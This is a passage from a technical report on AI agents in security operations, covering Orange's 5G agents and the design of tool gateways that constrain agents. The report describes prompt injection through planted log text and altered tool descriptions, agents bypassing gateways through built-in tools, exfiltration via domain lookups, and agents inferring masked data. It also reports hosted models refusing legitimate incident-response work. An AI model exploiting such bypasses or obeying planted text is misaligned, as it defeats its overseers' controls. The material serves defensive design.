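Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. The company has an interest in this advice because open-weight models are central to its business. Four days after the disclosure, its website carried Boudier's *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026), a guide to running such a model. Hencinski's *The Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a post for the security vendor Prophet Security, used the subtitle "Part Incident Report, Part Product Launch". The refusals are still believable because they match what Anthropic had said about its own classifiers.

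People usually choose a hosted model for its capability. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this investigation, but the hosted models refused too much of the work for a fair comparison. The gap between hosted and open-weight models also varies by task. The Stack reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in blind tests of web page code in July 2026, but this is weak evidence of how well it would investigate an attack.

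Running a model in-house removes the provider's classifier but not the refusals the model learned in training. Llama 3.3 still refused some of the students' requests. An organisation should test its chosen model on attack data from an old incident before relying on it. A self-run model then stays the same until its owner changes it, whereas a provider can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model at any time.

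Confidentiality is a stronger reason to use self-run models in an investigation than in ordinary office work. Attack logs can contain working passwords and keys, and Hugging Face kept all of these inside its own systems. Defenders also may not know at first who is behind an attack. If Hugging Face had sent the log to OpenAI for analysis, it would have given the evidence to the company whose models had carried out the intrusion.

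A hosted model costs almost nothing until someone uses it, but a self-run model needs expensive processors, which may sit idle between incidents, and staff who know how to operate them. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory. As an AI company, it also had people who could set up a new model during an emergency. A hospital or a small manufacturer would probably need to prepare much further ahead.

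An organisation can also use both a hosted model and one it runs itself. The hosted model could search ordinary logs, where refusals seem to be rare, while the self-run model handles malicious code and stolen credentials. The hosted agent would have to report each refusal as an unfinished step so that the other model or a person can take over.

### AI agents in Orange's 5G core

Orange's system is closer to threat hunting than Hugging Face's triage is, because it looks for unfamiliar behaviour that existing rules do not cover. It monitors the 5G core, the part of a mobile network that identifies subscribers and routes their data. Willem Berroubache, who leads security architecture for Orange's 5G core, described the design in InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* and in an earlier CNCF post, *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026).

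Monitoring software first records what programs ask the operating system to do. A small statistical model called an Isolation Forest then uses 17 measurements to score how unusual each sample is. It repeatedly splits the data at random points, and the fewer splits it takes to isolate a sample, the more unusual that sample is. Only samples that score above a threshold go to the language models. Berroubache's team added this filter after sending too many events to the agents caused high costs and delays. As with Sahay and colleagues' filter, an intruder's activity never reaches the agents if it looks ordinary.

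A triage agent examines each unusual sample and decides whether the pattern is new. If it is, one agent drafts a detection rule and another proposes a response, such as isolating part of the network. Neither agent can act alone. A reviewer agent submits each proposal to a set of rules written in code, which can approve it, reject it or send it to an analyst.

These rules depend on how much customer traffic the action could disrupt, whether staff could reverse it and how confident the agent is. In the published example, the system may isolate something automatically only if doing so would affect at most 0.2% of customer traffic and the agent's confidence is at least 0.9. Actions on certain sensitive parts of the network always require a person. However, the agent that proposes an action also estimates the disruption and its own confidence, so it could still get approval if it underestimates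 the disruption and is overconfident.

### What the 40% figure measures

InfoQ gives these results:

- The average time to detect an incident fell by about 40%, and so did the average time to respond.
- The agents produced more than 80 detection rules that Orange would not otherwise have written.
- The human work needed for each new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes.

Berroubache compared the system with Orange's previous one on the same types of incident. The figures came from an internal benchmark and the company's incident records, and no outside group checked them.

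The size of the benefit is unclear because the article gives neither the times nor the number of incidents. A 40% cut could mean six minutes instead of ten, or six days instead of ten. The new system also changed several things at once, including the statistical filter and the links between tools, so some of the improvement might not have come from the language models.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from everyday operation. In June 2026, CNCF published Berroubache's description of a platform still "in active development", with a rollout under way and faster detection as a goal. About five weeks later, the InfoQ article called the design a current production pattern with measured results. These descriptions can both be true if only part of the system was already running, but then the 40% result may apply to only some of the network.

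The number of new rules is similarly hard to interpret. The reviewer agent checked them and people inspected a sample, but the article does not report how many later caught an attack or how many false alarms they raised. If each rule would have taken three hours to write by hand, the agents saved about 220 hours of work on 80 rules. But Orange would not have written these rules without the agents, so the benefit depends on whether it needed them.

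Berroubache reports that the team underestimated the effort of writing the reviewer's policy. The code was short, but deciding how much disruption to allow from an automatic action took several rounds of work with the SOC. Berroubache would now add a second check after each action to see whether it had the intended effect. Berroubache also recommends assuming that a safety rule is inadequate if nobody has tried to break it, and warns that the platform is unsafe for an operator without engineers to maintain the policy.

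## How a gateway handles an agent's request

Suppose an analyst suspects that someone is using stolen passwords on the finance department's computers, and asks an AI agent to investigate. The agent asks the SIEM for 30 days of sign-in records for all staff. The gateway limits the request to seven days of records from the finance department's computers, and masks the names in the results. When the agent later asks to disable an account, the gateway holds the request until a person approves it. The gateway blocks another call because the tool is not on the agent's list of permitted tools.

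To handle an agent's request, the gateway has to establish who is asking, check the request against a policy, narrow its scope, attach a credential that the SIEM accepts, forward it, filter the response and log the decision. Two architectures cover most of these steps. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes a design for agents on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. This second paper reports no measurements, so it explains how the parts fit together but not how well they work.

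### Who is asking, and for whom

The gateway must identify both the agent that sent a request and the person the agent is working for. The same agent may serve Mensah, who is allowed to see sign-in records, and a trainee who is not. If the gateway checks only the agent's identity, the trainee can get the records by asking the agent for them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights to do something for a user who lacks them.

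Kodathala's gateway checks a signature on each user message instead of relying on what the agent's software reports about the user. The user's program computes the signature from the message and a secret key shared with the gateway. The signature covers the user's identifier, the session, a fingerprint of the message, the time, and a random number. By default, the gateway accepts a message only within a 300-second window. It also rejects any message that reuses a random number, so an attacker cannot capture a message and send it again.

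Every tool call must then identify the latest verified message in its session. An intruder might plant a false approval for a full export among the usernames in failed logins, and the agent may treat it as real. But the gateway bases the request's authority on Mensah's signed message, so the false approval gives the agent no extra rights.

The signature does not help if the injected text asks for something Mensah is allowed to do. Kodathala acknowledges that only the limits on arguments and the number of calls apply in that case. This is a serious gap for hunting, because analysts can usually access the records that an intruder wants the agent to misuse or ignore.

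Verified messages also expire, so an overnight hunt would need either new messages from Mensah or a designated system identity, which aiAuthZ supports. An agent that runs under a system identity is not limited by an analyst's rights, so its own policy has to be stricter.

### Checking the tool and its arguments

A policy for Mensah's hunt could look like this:

```
default: refuse

when hunting-agent acts for an analyst:

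  search_signins:
    allow
    period:    last 7 days at most
    machines:  finance department only
    results:   mask user names

  disable_account:
    hold for the duty manager
    limit:     one account per request
    approval:  expires after 15 minutes
```

Under the first line, the gateway refuses calls to any tool that has no rule, such as `export_mailbox`. The configuration that comes with aiAuthZ also refuses unlisted tools, and it returns the refusal as an error with a reason, so the agent's software cannot mistake it for an empty result. In a hunt, this distinguishes a search that found no suspicious mail from one that the agent was not allowed to run.

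Giving a reason for a refusal also shows a hijacked agent which rule to work around. Defenders can watch for such workarounds, and Podala Narasimha considers a sudden rise in refused calls a strong sign of attempted prompt injection.

A list of permitted tools is not enough, because the same tool can be safe or harmful depending on its arguments. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program run. Asking for three copies is routine, but asking for zero shuts the program down. After checking the user's role, aiAuthZ therefore checks the arguments, including file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data to be written. It then limits how often anyone can call each tool. Without this limit, an agent could copy the finance department's records through hundreds of small, permitted searches.

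Even a short policy can contain mistakes. According to a table in Podala Narasimha's paper, agents may restart programs in a development environment without approval. But the paper's sample policy covers restarts only in production, so it would block one in development. Because the policy denies by default, this mistake only blocks legitimate work, but a similar omission in a policy that allows by default could let a harmful call through.

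The policy also depends on tools staying the same after they are approved. A supplier, or an attacker who has broken into the supplier, could later add hidden instructions to a tool's description, which the agent reads. In the Kubernetes design, the gateway stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each description at approval and quarantines the tool's server if the description changes. Checking the hash would not reveal a change to the tool's code if the description stayed the same, so the design also requires signed program files.

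### Narrowing the search

The gateway changes Mensah's search as follows:

| | The agent's request | After the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 days | 7 days |
| Machines | All | Finance department |
| People | All staff | Anyone who signed in to those machines |
| Names in the results | Real names | Labels such as user-17 |

In both published architectures, the gateway applies its policy to the call as the agent wrote it, so it would refuse the 30-day search and the agent would have to try again with a narrower one. A gateway that narrows the search itself avoids this retry, but if the results don't show the change, the agent may report that it found nothing suspicious in 30 days after searching only seven. The gateway should therefore return the limits it applied with the results, and the agent should include them in its report.

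The gateway also has to determine what a search covers before narrowing it. If the tool has separate fields for the period and the machines, the gateway can replace their values. If the tool accepts any query in the SIEM's language, the gateway has to parse the query and find every table and time filter in it. A search tool with fixed fields is easier to control, but it prevents the agent from asking some questions an expert hunter would ask.

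A seven-day search will sometimes be too short, for instance if the first password was stolen three weeks ago. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a procedure for widening access during a task, called step-up authorization. The server refuses the call and lists the permissions, or scopes, that the call requires. The agent's software then requests a new token, a temporary digital pass, with those scopes. The server may work out the scopes from the call's arguments, so a 30-day search could require a different scope from a seven-day one.

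When the software requests new scopes, it should also request its old ones so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. As a result, an agent's rights tend to grow as a hunt moves from sign-ins to email to servers. By the end, the agent may have all the access the organisation tried to withhold at the beginning. Using a separate, narrow token for each new line of inquiry would limit this, but it would require more approvals.

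### Delegation and impersonation

The simplest way to give an agent access to the SIEM is impersonation, which means letting the agent use Mensah's credential. The SIEM treats every request as Mensah's, so the agent can do whatever Mensah can do, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them made a request.

With delegation, the agent acts for Mensah under a credential that identifies both of them, and has only the rights they share:

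rights in this hunt = Mensah's rights ∩ the agent's rights

Suppose Mensah may search sign-ins, read mailboxes and disable accounts, while the agent may search sign-ins, request that an account be disabled and edit detection rules. In this hunt, the agent can search sign-ins and request that an account be disabled. The agent lacks permission to read mailboxes and Mensah lacks permission to edit detection rules, so the agent can do neither.

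Podala Narasimha implements delegation with an extension of OAuth, the standard that gives one program limited access to another without a password. The gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one with separate fields for the user and the agent. The target system then authorises only actions that both are allowed to take.

The design also allows restricted impersonation inside Kubernetes. The agent connects under its own account and asks Kubernetes to check a request against a named person's permissions. An administrator limits which people the agent may name, and the log records both identities. This solves the logging problem, but the agent still gets all of that person's permissions unless another rule reduces them.

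### Short-lived tokens and credential brokers

A stolen token that expires after ten minutes gives an attacker at most ten minutes of access. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them. Expiry does little against a hijacked agent, which can keep requesting new tokens for as long as the gateway recognises it. For this case, Podala Narasimha recommends a rehearsed shutdown procedure that revokes the agent's identity, stops its program, cuts its network access and ends its gateway sessions.

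A credential broker keeps passwords and keys away from the agent. In aiAuthZ, the agent refers to a secret by name, for example as the SIEM key. Once the gateway has authorised the call, it replaces the name with the real key and forwards the call. In the Kubernetes design, the tool servers fetch secrets themselves and never include them in their results. Podala Narasimha explains that "an agent that never sees a secret cannot be induced to leak it".

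This works less well for hunting agents because the records they search may also contain secrets, as the attack logs at Hugging Face did. A broker can protect the key to the SIEM, but the gateway has to filter the search results to protect passwords in its records.

A broker also makes the gateway a more valuable target, because the machine holds credentials for the SIEM, the email system and the account directory. An intruder who takes it over can reach those systems without tricking an agent. Kodathala states that the design fails if the gateway machine is fully compromised.

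### Forwarding the call and filtering the response

Some gateways don't receive the system's response. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a decision to allow or refuse a call, and the agent's software makes the call. In this mode, the gateway cannot mask names, and a refusal blocks the call only if the agent's software enforces it. In an optional mode, aiAuthZ forwards permitted calls itself. Mensah's gateway needs to work this way to attach the real credential and filter the results.

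The gateway replaces each name in the sign-in records with a label, and it must use the same label for the same account throughout the hunt. Otherwise the agent could not tell that one account had signed in to 14 machines. The label should also show the account type, so that the agent can recognise the backup service. Working hours and machine names can still reveal who someone is.

Passwords, keys and other personal data also need to be removed. Podala Narasimha removes them in the log tools, before the agent reads the results, partly because the agent may run on an outside company's model. In that case, whatever the agent reads goes to that company, and no rule about tool calls can prevent it.

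The gateway can also limit the size of a response, remove formatting that attackers use to hide instructions, and label the text as data from an outside source. Podala Narasimha regards these steps only as basic precautions, because the agent may still follow an instruction that gets through.

Cleaning the text can also destroy evidence in a hunt. If a gateway deleted a username from a failed login because it contained instructions for the agent, it would protect the agent but hide one of the most useful records in the search. It would be better to replace the text with a warning and keep the original for Mensah.

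### Holding a request for a person

The agent concludes that someone has stolen user-17's password and asks the gateway to disable the account. The gateway translates the label back into a name and finds that the account belongs to Okafor, an IT administrator. It pauses the request and shows the duty manager the real name, the agent's reason and exactly what the request would do.

The approval has to apply to this request alone. If the gateway recorded only that the manager had approved an account lockout, the agent could use that approval to lock a different account. The Kubernetes design links each approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. If the agent later changes the account in the request, the hash no longer matches and the gateway requires a new approval. Each approval also expires.

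Other things can change while a request waits. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore links permission to the final version of the action, the policy in force and the evidence behind the decision. If any of these changes in a way that matters, the system has to decide again. Missing, outdated, unknown or contradictory evidence never counts in favour of an action. In Mensah's hunt, if Okafor explains the logins while the request is waiting, the gateway should cancel it.

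The permission also works only once. Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated payments by making 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission. Exactly one attempt succeeded in each of 100 trials. Their demonstration kept its records in one program's memory, so an organisation with several gateways would still need a reliable way to share these records between them.

MCP has its own way to ask a person for confirmation. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the server can answer a call with a question, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. This is convenient for small choices, but the answer passes through the agent's software, and an attacker who controls that software could fake it. For an action such as disabling an account, the manager should approve on a separate page that the agent cannot reach.

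Even then, the manager may approve a bad request, because the agent wrote the reason for it, possibly influenced by text that an intruder planted. Podala Narasimha also warns of approval fatigue, which is more likely if the gateway holds many routine requests.

### Read-only and response powers

Podala Narasimha sorts tools by how much they can change, and gives agents less freedom in systems that people depend on:

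| What the tool does | Development | Staging (a rehearsal copy) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Proposes a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the proposal |
| Makes a change | Automatic | Notifies a person | Needs approval |
| Deletes | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

In a SOC, searching sign-ins is a read, disabling an account is a change, and drafting a ticket that asks the IT department to reset Okafor's password is a proposal. Many responses could be proposals, which lets the organisation use its existing review process. But this is slower, and an intruder could keep using the account in the meantime.

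A hijacked agent with read-only access can still leak what it reads, even though the table makes reading look harmless. Podala Narasimha uses a rule of thumb, popularised by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires an agent to combine three things: text from untrusted sources, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. A hunting agent needs the first two to do its job, so defenders should concentrate on removing the third.

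In the Kubernetes design, the agent can connect only to the gateway, the model and the service that looks up network addresses. The lookup service needs attention because the hypothetical thief in the finance department used such lookups to send out stolen accounts. Tools that check suspicious web domains pose the same problem. An injected instruction could make the agent look up a domain name that contains confidential data, and the attacker who owns the domain would receive it. A policy can restrict such tools to domains that already appear in the organisation's logs.

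Podala Narasimha also suggests splitting the agent in two. One agent reads the logs but cannot act, and the other plans and requests actions but sees only a structured summary of what the first one read. Instructions in a log then cannot reach the planning agent directly, but they can still distort the summary. If the summary falsely reports that Okafor's account is compromised, the planning agent may ask to disable it.

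### Logging the decision

The log should contain the agent, the user, the original request, the narrowed version, the decision and the policy version. If it had only the narrowed version, an investigator would not know that the agent had asked for records about all staff. Podala Narasimha gives every step of a task the same identifier, so an investigator can follow the task from the original alert to the target system's log.

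An intruder may want to alter this log. In aiAuthZ, each record contains a hash calculated from its own contents, its number and the previous record's hash:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, recordₙ)

SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any part of its input changes. Someone who edits record 40 therefore also has to recalculate every later hash. An intruder with full control of the database could do that, so Kodathala recommends regularly storing the latest hash somewhere else.

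Sign-in records are personal data, which an organisation may eventually have to delete. The gateway in aiAuthZ can erase the encrypted contents of old requests without breaking the chain, because it calculates the hashes from fingerprints of the contents. The log still proves that a request took place and what the gateway decided. It does not record calls that bypassed the gateway.

### What MCP requires and leaves open

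Authorization is optional in MCP. The current version, from July 2026, recommends its authorization rules for servers that agents reach over the web. These rules don't cover local servers, which run on the same computer as the agent's software and exchange text with it directly. Local servers take their credentials from the computer's settings, so a long-lived key may be on the same computer as an agent that reads hostile text.

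A server that does support authorization has to follow several strict rules:

- The agent's software must send a token with every request, and must name the server it wants the token for.
- The server must reject any token that was not issued for it.
- If the server calls another system, it must use a separate token and must not pass on the one it received.

Under the last rule, Mensah's agent presents a token for the gateway, and the gateway needs its own token for the SIEM. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if a server passes the original token along, the agent might use that token to call the SIEM directly and avoid the gateway's limits. The SIEM's log might also attribute requests to the wrong source, and a thief with a stolen token could use the server to extract data.

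Gateways that connect to outside services face another attack. Suppose the gateway is registered with a cloud email service under a single identity. An employee approves the connection once, and a cookie in the employee's browser records the approval. An attacker then registers their own program with the gateway and sends the employee a link. When the employee opens it, the email service finds the cookie and skips its approval page, and the attacker's program receives a code that gives it access in the employee's name. MCP therefore requires such gateways to get the user's consent for each new program before contacting the outside service.

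MCP's maintainers have not yet settled how an agent should prove its own identity. In their roadmap of 16 November, they write that authorization today is "built around a person approving access in a browser" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but a hunting agent that works overnight has nobody at a browser. They add that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. They plan a standard way to handle agent identities and delegation, and aim to release the next version on 30 March 2027, though they describe the roadmap as their current thinking and not a firm commitment.

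For now, an organisation that wants the kind of delegation Podala Narasimha describes has to build it from existing OAuth standards. It also has to write its own rules on how many days of records an agent may read, whose names to mask and which actions to hold, because MCP's authorization rules deal with tokens and scopes.

### Where to put the checks

An organisation can check an agent's requests at four points:

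| Placement | What it sees | What can go around it | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Destinations, and the tool names that MCP copies into request headers | Local tools and other network routes | Little, if the organisation already has a proxy |
| Tool gateway | The full call, the agent and user, and the response if it forwards calls | Tools built into the agent's software, and keys left on the agent's machine | A new shared service, and rules for every tool |
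| Component beside each agent | Calls to both local and remote tools | An attacker who controls the agent's machine | One copy per agent to update and monitor |
| Check in the target system | Every request to that system, including direct ones | Copies of the data in other systems | Separate rules for every system |

The July version of MCP requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, a short label outside the main message, so a network proxy can block calls to `disable_account` without reading the whole message. Tool makers can have selected arguments copied into headers too. MCP's release announcement says gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly".

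The detailed Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind this change limits how far the header values can be trusted, because they come from the agent's software and an attacker could label a request to disable an account as a harmless search. It requires servers to reject requests whose headers and contents differ, and forbids treating the values as trusted input for security decisions. It also advises proxies that enforce rules on the values to refuse older versions of MCP, which lack this check. A proxy is therefore suitable for coarse filtering, but something else still has to verify that Mensah may see the finance department's records.

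A tool gateway can check all of this, but only for calls that reach it. Kodathala connected two kinds of agent software to aiAuthZ without turning off their built-in tools for running commands, opening files and browsing the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that checks the agent's configuration for overlapping tools. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is the credential broker, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no key to use.

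A component running beside each agent can cover calls to local tools, which don't pass through a remote gateway. Its protection depends on how well the organisation isolates it. Kodathala argues that whoever takes over an agent can switch off a permission check that runs inside the agent's own process. A separate program with its own account is harder to tamper with, but it still runs on the same machine as software that reads text written by attackers.

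Checks in the target system still work if someone bypasses the gateway. Podala Narasimha adds rules to Kubernetes itself that stop agents from deleting programs or reducing them to zero copies, even if an attacker calls Kubernetes directly with a stolen token. However, the paper's sample rule applies only to the agents' own accounts, and in this design the changes reach Kubernetes from tool servers, which have different accounts. The paper mentions elsewhere that such rules should cover both kinds of account. If a defender copied the sample unchanged, it would not block a call from a tool server that the gateway had wrongly allowed, which is the case the backup check is meant for.

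The equivalent for Mensah's hunt is a SIEM account for the gateway that can read only sign-in records. A mistake in the gateway's policy could then expose too many sign-ins but no email. The SIEM usually has no information about why the agent requested a record, so it cannot replace the gateway's finer checks. Podala Narasimha deliberately repeats some rules in both places and warns that the copies can become inconsistent unless somebody tests them together.

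### Central and local control

In a basic MCP setup, each employee decides which servers an AI agent may use on their behalf. An optional extension moves this decision to the organisation's identity provider, the system that already manages staff logins. According to the Model Context Protocol page on the extension, an IT or security team can then manage access in one place. The agent's software exchanges proof of the user's identity for a grant, then exchanges the grant for a token at the outside service. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that this removes the need for approval in a browser.

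Central control makes it easy to withdraw an agent's access everywhere at once. But a central team may not know that a particular hunt needs 30 days of records, and a slow request process would give analysts a reason to use tools outside the gateway. The SOC can decide such details better, although it has an incentive to give its own agents broad access.

Most organisations will probably want both, so they have to decide which rule applies when two conflict. In aiAuthZ, a policy for one user takes precedence over the policy for the workspace, which takes precedence over the built-in default. A careless exception for Mensah could therefore override a stricter rule for the whole team. In Wu and colleagues' design, a local policy can add to the central policy's conditions but never weaken them, so both policies must permit an action. This suits sensitive records better. If the central limit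 is 30 days, the SOC can set a limit of seven for ordinary hunts and raise it up to 30 when a case requires.

### When the gateway fails

If the gateway crashes during a hunt, the organisation can either refuse the agent's requests or let them through unchecked. Refusing them, known as failing closed, stops the hunt, and an intruder may overload the gateway to cause this. Letting them through, known as failing open, is usually worse, because an intruder can then remove the limits on the agent by crashing the gateway.

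The sample rule in the Kubernetes design fails closed, meaning that Kubernetes rejects a change if it cannot evaluate the rule. A credential broker effectively does the same, since the agent has no key to the SIEM while the broker is down. To keep the hunt going, an organisation could run a second gateway or let analysts search the SIEM by hand under their own accounts. Someone should test the manual route beforehand.

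Parts of a gateway can also fail separately. If the masking program stops, the gateway should withhold the results instead of returning real names. If nobody answers the request to disable Okafor's account, the request should expire and the gateway should alert someone else, because the intruder may still be using the password. If the log is full, the gateway could reasonably keep allowing a few narrow searches, but it should refuse to disable accounts until it can record who approved the action.

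## What can and cannot be proved about gateways

Testing a gateway shows how it handles the attacks the testers tried. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, explained why such tests cannot prove that a system is secure. Teams of testers had been breaking into military and commercial computers, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson argued that if a team ever failed, nobody would know whether the system was secure, because the result depended so heavily on the team's skill.

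A proof can cover every possible request, including attacks nobody has thought of, but only under stated assumptions. For example, a gateway can provably keep an agent's own policy within the limits set by the owner of the data. It is also provable that a gateway that only watches what an agent does cannot exactly enforce the policy "leak nothing about our customers".

### The reference monitor

Anderson's report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data. It must meet three conditions: programs always go through it, they cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Wu and colleagues call these complete mediation, tamper resistance and verifiability. A gateway that met all three would be a reference monitor for tool calls.

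*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made complete mediation a general design principle, which requires a system to check every access to every object. Kodathala's test agents violated this principle when they used built-in tools and never called the gateway. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a tool from the list an agent sees does not stop the agent from calling it. MCP servers can also send agents files and ready-made prompts, which a gateway that handles only tool calls will miss.

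Tamper resistance is easier to achieve. The agent must not be able to change the policy, its own identity or the record of its past actions. Running the gateway on a separate machine, as Kodathala does, can prevent a hijacked agent from changing any of these.

Verifiability is the hardest condition to meet. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of large general-purpose systems, which is a good reason to keep the critical part small. The code that compares a request with a policy can be short, but a gateway also needs code that translates each tool's requests and results into the policy's terms, such as by recording which field holds an employee's name. Millstone and colleagues call this code a connector, and the policy cannot control anything the connector leaves out. They cite a 2026 survey of 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only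 234 of 1,856 tools came with a description of their output format. For the other tools, someone has to write a description and keep it up to date.

A gateway that uses a language model to judge requests does not meet this condition, because nobody can check the model's output for every request in advance.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records. Staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory so that it could save the statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused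 deputy because it used its own permission to act on the user's behalf.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Staff added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with the company's token and the debugging output with a token from the user. A user without a token for the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

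An AI agent with a credential for the whole SIEM is much like the compiler. It has broad authority from the organisation, and it reads both the analyst's request and text that an intruder may have planted. Narrower tokens only partly solve the problem. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the user's output, so they could assign the right token to each. A language model has no such separation between the analyst's request and the other text it reads, so planted text can still make the agent misuse the analyst's own token.

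Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, call an AI agent a deputy "whose judgment is generated". They argue that earlier access control assumed trusted code determined which requests a program could make, whereas an agent decides what to request as it works.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Even a perfect reference monitor cannot enforce every policy. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved this for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before it breaks the policy. Call the sequence of steps in one run an execution. A monitor of this kind can enforce a policy only if

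1. the policy judges each execution by itself, without comparing it with other possible executions;
2. nothing that happens after a violation can repair it;
3. every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some particular bad thing never happens. If p(τ) means that execution τ complies with the policy, the second condition is

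if p(τ) is false, then p(τ followed by σ) is false for every σ.

The monitor needs this condition because it has no information about the program's future steps. If it allowed a violation that a later step could repair, the program might stop before taking that step.

One of Schneider's examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program when it tries to send a message. A gateway can enforce "never disable an account without approval" in a similar way.

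"Every hunt ends with a report" is not a safety property, because an unfinished hunt could still produce a report, so a violation never becomes certain. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes the policy a safety property, because a violation is certain once the deadline passes without a report. But a gateway still cannot enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the gateway stops the agent. Gateways therefore cannot enforce some safety properties either.

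Information-flow policies, which limit what people can infer from a program's behaviour, fail the first condition. Suppose an agent's public report must reveal nothing about whether a customer is in debt, and the agent writes "No action needed". If it would have written "Contact the customer" about someone in debt, the report reveals that this customer is not in debt. The monitor cannot detect this because it has access only to the report the agent actually wrote.

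Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter policy. For example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file stops the program from sending the file's contents, but it also stops every harmless message after the read.

### What editing requests adds

Many gateways also change requests and results, rather than just stopping them. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) proved that a monitor that can suppress and insert steps can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. The monitor holds back a series of steps, lets the program proceed as if they had happened, and releases them once the whole series complies with the policy.

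Suppose a policy requires a ticket for every locked account. An agent that has locked an account but not yet opened a ticket violates the policy, but it can fix this by opening one, so the policy is not a safety property. An editing gateway could hold the lock request until the agent opens a ticket, then forward both. If the agent never opened one, the account would stay unlocked.

This works only for steps that the monitor can convincingly fake. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide whether to send it. Searches have the same problem, because a hunting agent needs real results before it can choose its next query.

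Later models are closer to how gateways work. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) showed that monitors can enforce more than safety properties even when they must return a result for every action. *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results* (Ligatti and Reddy, 2010) modelled monitors that can also change those results, as a gateway does when it masks names. But changing results does not solve the information-flow problem, because the monitor still sees only one execution.

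### Keeping an agent within the data owner's limits

Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda, proved two useful properties of a gateway design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. In this design, the owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the maximum access. A separate policy for each agent can narrow that access. Suppose the two policies for a hunting agent were as follows:

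| | Owner's policy | Agent's policy | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Last 30 days | Last 90 days | Last 30 days |
| Machines | Finance and sales | Finance and personnel | Finance |
| Fields in the results | Time, machine, account | Time, account, home address | Time, account |
| Records per search | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Disabling an account | Hold for approval | Allow | Hold for approval |

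In each row, the gateway takes either the stricter value or the overlap between the two policies. The last column therefore never exceeds the owner's, whatever the agent's policy contains. In symbols,

Plan(S, A) ≤ Plan(S),

where S is the owner's policy, A is the agent's policy, and ≤ means that the left side allows nothing the right side forbids.

The order in which the gateway finds the matching rules does not matter either, because the smaller of 30 and 90 is 30 whichever comes first. By contrast, many firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so moving a rule can let through traffic that should be blocked.

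The proofs depend on five assumptions:

- Every request and response passes through the gateway, which knows which agent is calling.
- The gateway refuses anything the owner has not permitted, and the policies stay fixed during the comparison.
- Connectors combine the agent's search conditions with the policy's correctly.
- If the gateway removes a field from a requested change, the stored value stays as it was.
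- A held request does not change while it waits, and any approval applies only to that request.

The third assumption is easy to break. Suppose an agent searches for failed logins or administrator logins, and the gateway adds a condition for the finance department:

```
failed = true OR admin = true AND department = "finance"
```

Many query languages evaluate `AND` before `OR`, so this search returns failed logins from every department. The gateway has to put brackets around the agent's part, or refuse the search if it cannot combine the conditions safely. In 65 trials in the researchers' own experiments, a fault in a simulated service widened the search after the gateway had combined the two sets of conditions. The proof remained valid but did not apply to those searches.

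The guarantee about hidden fields is also narrow. It ensures that an email address the gateway removes will not appear in the response, but the agent may still work it out. In four trials, agents reconstructed a hidden address from a person's name and the usual format of addresses at that domain. Another agent searched on the hidden field and used the number of matches to learn which names it contained. These are information-flow leaks, which Schneider showed a monitor cannot rule out exactly. Rounding the counts or limiting the number of searches might help, but Millstone and colleagues have not tested either.

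### Narrowing access when agents delegate

An agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent, which an intruder can also hijack. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a gateway design that allows an action only if six conditions hold:

- The caller has a verified identity in the chain that leads back to the user.
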